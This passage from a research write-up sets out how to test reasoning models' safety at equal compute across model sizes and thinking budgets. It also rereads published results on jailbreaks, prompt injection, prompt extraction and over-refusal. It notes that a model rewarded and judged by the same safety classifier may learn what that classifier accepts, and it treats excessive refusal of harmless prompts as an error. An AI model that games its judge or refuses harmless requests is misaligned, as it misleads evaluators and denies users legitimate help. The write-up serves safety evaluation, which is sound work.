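| Model size | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 billion | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 16 billion | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
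| 32 billion | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |

Comparing cells down a column gives the effect of model size at equal thinking length, b, and comparing across a row gives the effect of thinking, c. Comparing the four cells marked 32, from the small example model at 4,000 tokens to the large one at 500, gives b − c.

Testing the whole grid takes little compute compared with training. Running Ri and colleagues' 5,385 prompts once in all 16 cells would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 0.15% of the compute used in the small model's RL run, so saving compute is a poor reason to test each model at only one budget. Repeated attacks take more compute, but 100 attempts at each of 2,500 harmful prompts in each cell would still use only about 7% as much as that run.

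#### Choose prompts, attackers and judges

The test needs plainly harmful requests, adversarial versions of them, and harmless requests that look suspicious. The prompts have to be hard enough to distinguish the models. In Ri and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b complied with 4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 45% of those in FORTRESS, a set covering national-security and public-safety risks. It refused 8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 58% of those in OR-Bench-Hard. If the test used only one benchmark for each type of error, a model's measured error rate could depend heavily on which benchmark was chosen.

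The comparison should give attackers the same number of attempts in every cell, let them adapt to each cell, and report their compute separately. A fixed set of prompts that broke the small model may work poorly on the large one only because nobody designed them for it.

The safety score must not include response length. One of the ten measures in *SafeRBench*'s overall score favors responses that are longer and have longer sentences. It accounts for only a twelfth of the total, but in a study of thinking length it would give longer thinking budgets an advantage unrelated to harm. The judge should also be independent of training. Balaji and colleagues used versions of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, both to reward the model and to score its responses, so some of the improvement may reflect the model learning what that classifier accepts.

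#### Plot the results and their uncertainty

For each model size, the researcher plots attack success and over-refusal against average FLOPs per answer, including those for the prompt and attention. Each effort setting can be a separate point, as in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*. The researcher can then compare sizes at equal FLOPs per answer by reading along a vertical line. The researcher repeats the plot for checkpoints matched by RL steps and for checkpoints matched by RL FLOPs.

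Comparing models at lifetime parity requires stating how many answers each will produce, and may require a wider grid. At a trillion answers, the small example model gets about 4,300 tokens per answer, close to the grid's last column. At 10 billion, it gets 35,800 by the 2N rule. Extrapolating that far from results at 4,000 tokens would be unsafe because the effect of thinking may level off or reverse. The ladder can't be used to compare models at equal training compute, because all its models share the same pretraining text.

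With 2,500 harmful prompts and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two cells has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points if the samples are independent. Using the same prompts in every cell usually narrows this margin. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* uses a suitable method to estimate the uncertainty. It repeatedly resamples whole requests, keeping each request's results together, so that 45 responses to one request aren't treated as 45 independent observations.

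A comparison with one training run at each of four model sizes has only four models from which to estimate the effect of size, and testing them on more prompts can't reduce the uncertainty from training. Tan and colleagues repeated each configuration three times. If that is too expensive, repeating only the smallest and largest runs would at least show whether the gap between them exceeds the normal variation between runs of the same size.

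### Rereading published results at equal compute

#### Open models with forced budgets

Wu and colleagues' study contains several usable pairs, because budget forcing keeps actual reasoning lengths close to the assigned ones. By the 2N rule, an 8-billion-parameter model at 16,000 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model at 4,000 tokens each use 2.56 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. When attention is included, Qwen3-8B uses about a fifth more compute than Qwen3-32B at these lengths, so the larger model needs roughly 4,800 tokens to match it.

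On harmful requests, comparing the models at equal compute should give nearly the same result as comparing them at equal length. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate stayed flat with additional thinking, so the gap between it and the larger model did not change.

The choice matters more for prompt injection. QwQ-32B's resistance rose from about 35% to 75% as its budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, an average of 5.5 points per doubling. If an 8-billion-parameter model gained at the same rate, its two additional doublings would add 11 points, so a 32-billion-parameter model would need to lead by more than 11 points at equal length to stay ahead at equal compute. On prompt extraction, QwQ-32B gained about 20 points over the same range, so the required lead would be about 5.5 points. These figures are rough because much of the gain may come at the shortest budgets, and smaller models may benefit less.

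Qwen also trained these models differently. According to the Qwen3 technical report, it distilled the 8-billion-parameter model from larger models, while the 32-billion-parameter model went through its own reasoning RL, so a difference between them could come from training instead of size. The study's best-matched pairs are the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models distilled from R1, and the versions of both with additional STAR-1 safety training. For these pairs, generating 16,000 tokens with the smaller model uses about as much compute as generating 7,000 with the larger one.

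#### The two gpt-oss models

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested both gpt-oss models on all 520 AdvBench requests, divided into pieces, at default effort. The table shows the percentage of safe responses, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Unrelated text added | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 (84.1–88.2) | 91.1 (89.3–92.7) |
| 16,000 tokens | 62.7 (59.7–65.6) | 61.5 (58.7–64.4) |
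| 64,000 tokens | 51.4 (48.4–54.4) | 46.3 (43.4–49.2) |

The larger model was safer without added text, no safer at 16,000 tokens, and probably less safe at 64,000. It also used about 1.4 times as much compute per token, based on active parameters.

When the input is long, the smaller model could use the compute it saves on processing it to think for much longer than either model usually does. Processing 16,000 tokens takes gpt-oss-120b about 4.8 × 10¹³ FLOPs more than gpt-oss-20b, enough for the smaller model to write another 6,700 tokens. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b averaged only about 1,000 tokens of reasoning, assuming four characters per token, so it used less compute than gpt-oss-120b at its default setting. On 100 of the requests, the smaller model gave safe responses 76% of the time at high effort, while the larger one averaged 58% at its default.

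This is the clearest published case in which a smaller model with longer thinking looks safer at equal or lower compute, but the case is narrow. It depends on each request processing the long text afresh. If the text were already cached, the smaller model would use more compute than the larger one because of its longer chain. The paper also doesn't report over-refusal for gpt-oss-20b at high effort, so the model may just have become more cautious. Raising the larger model's effort improved its safety in the same study, and an operator could do this with very little additional compute.

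The comparison also can't isolate size, because the two models differ greatly in total parameters and training compute, and may differ in RL or safety training. The results can help an operator choose between the two finished models, but they don't show what would happen if a developer changed only the size.

#### The nearest study to the full design

Searches turned up no safety study that varies both model size and thinking budget and reports FLOPs, though one may exist. *SafeRBench* varies size and switches thinking on and off, but doesn't set token budgets. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports FLOPs for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with and without thinking, and includes a safety category. But it tests how well the models judge other models' responses, not what they refuse.

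Balaji and colleagues come closest to a compute-matched safety comparison. They applied the same safety training to models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on 60 jailbreak prompts at 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 thinking tokens. Longer thinking improved the safety scores. But with one response per prompt, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 6 points, and they didn't use harmless prompts to check whether the models had also become more cautious.

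The existing experiment measured compute as time on an Nvidia A100 chip handling one request at a time. The smaller model wrote 71.6 tokens a second and the larger one 31.0, so the smaller model gets 2.3 times as many tokens at equal time. It would get 5.3 times as many at equal FLOPs. If the larger model writes 512 tokens, the smaller one could write about 1,200 in the same time or 2,700 with the same FLOPs. The experiment already tested lengths above and below both figures, so a similar one that used more prompts, included harmless requests and recorded FLOPs could provide much of the missing comparison.

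### Reporting checklist

- Active and total parameters, pretraining tokens, and any parent or teacher model.
- Rollout tokens generated and trained on, RL steps and RL FLOPs, with the checkpoint used for each comparison.
- Safety training data, and the numerical precision of each model during testing.
- The method of controlling length, the assigned budgets, and the share of responses that reached the limit.
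- The distribution of realized tokens, separately for refusals and other responses.
- The FLOP formula, including attention, the prompt, caching, discarded attempts and any filter.
- Attack success and over-refusal for every size and budget, including unfavorable cells.
- The attacker's type, number of attempts, ability to adapt and own compute.
- The judge, the text it saw, and any role it had in training.
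- Results at equal length, equal FLOPs per answer and a stated deployment volume, with the number of training runs behind each interval.
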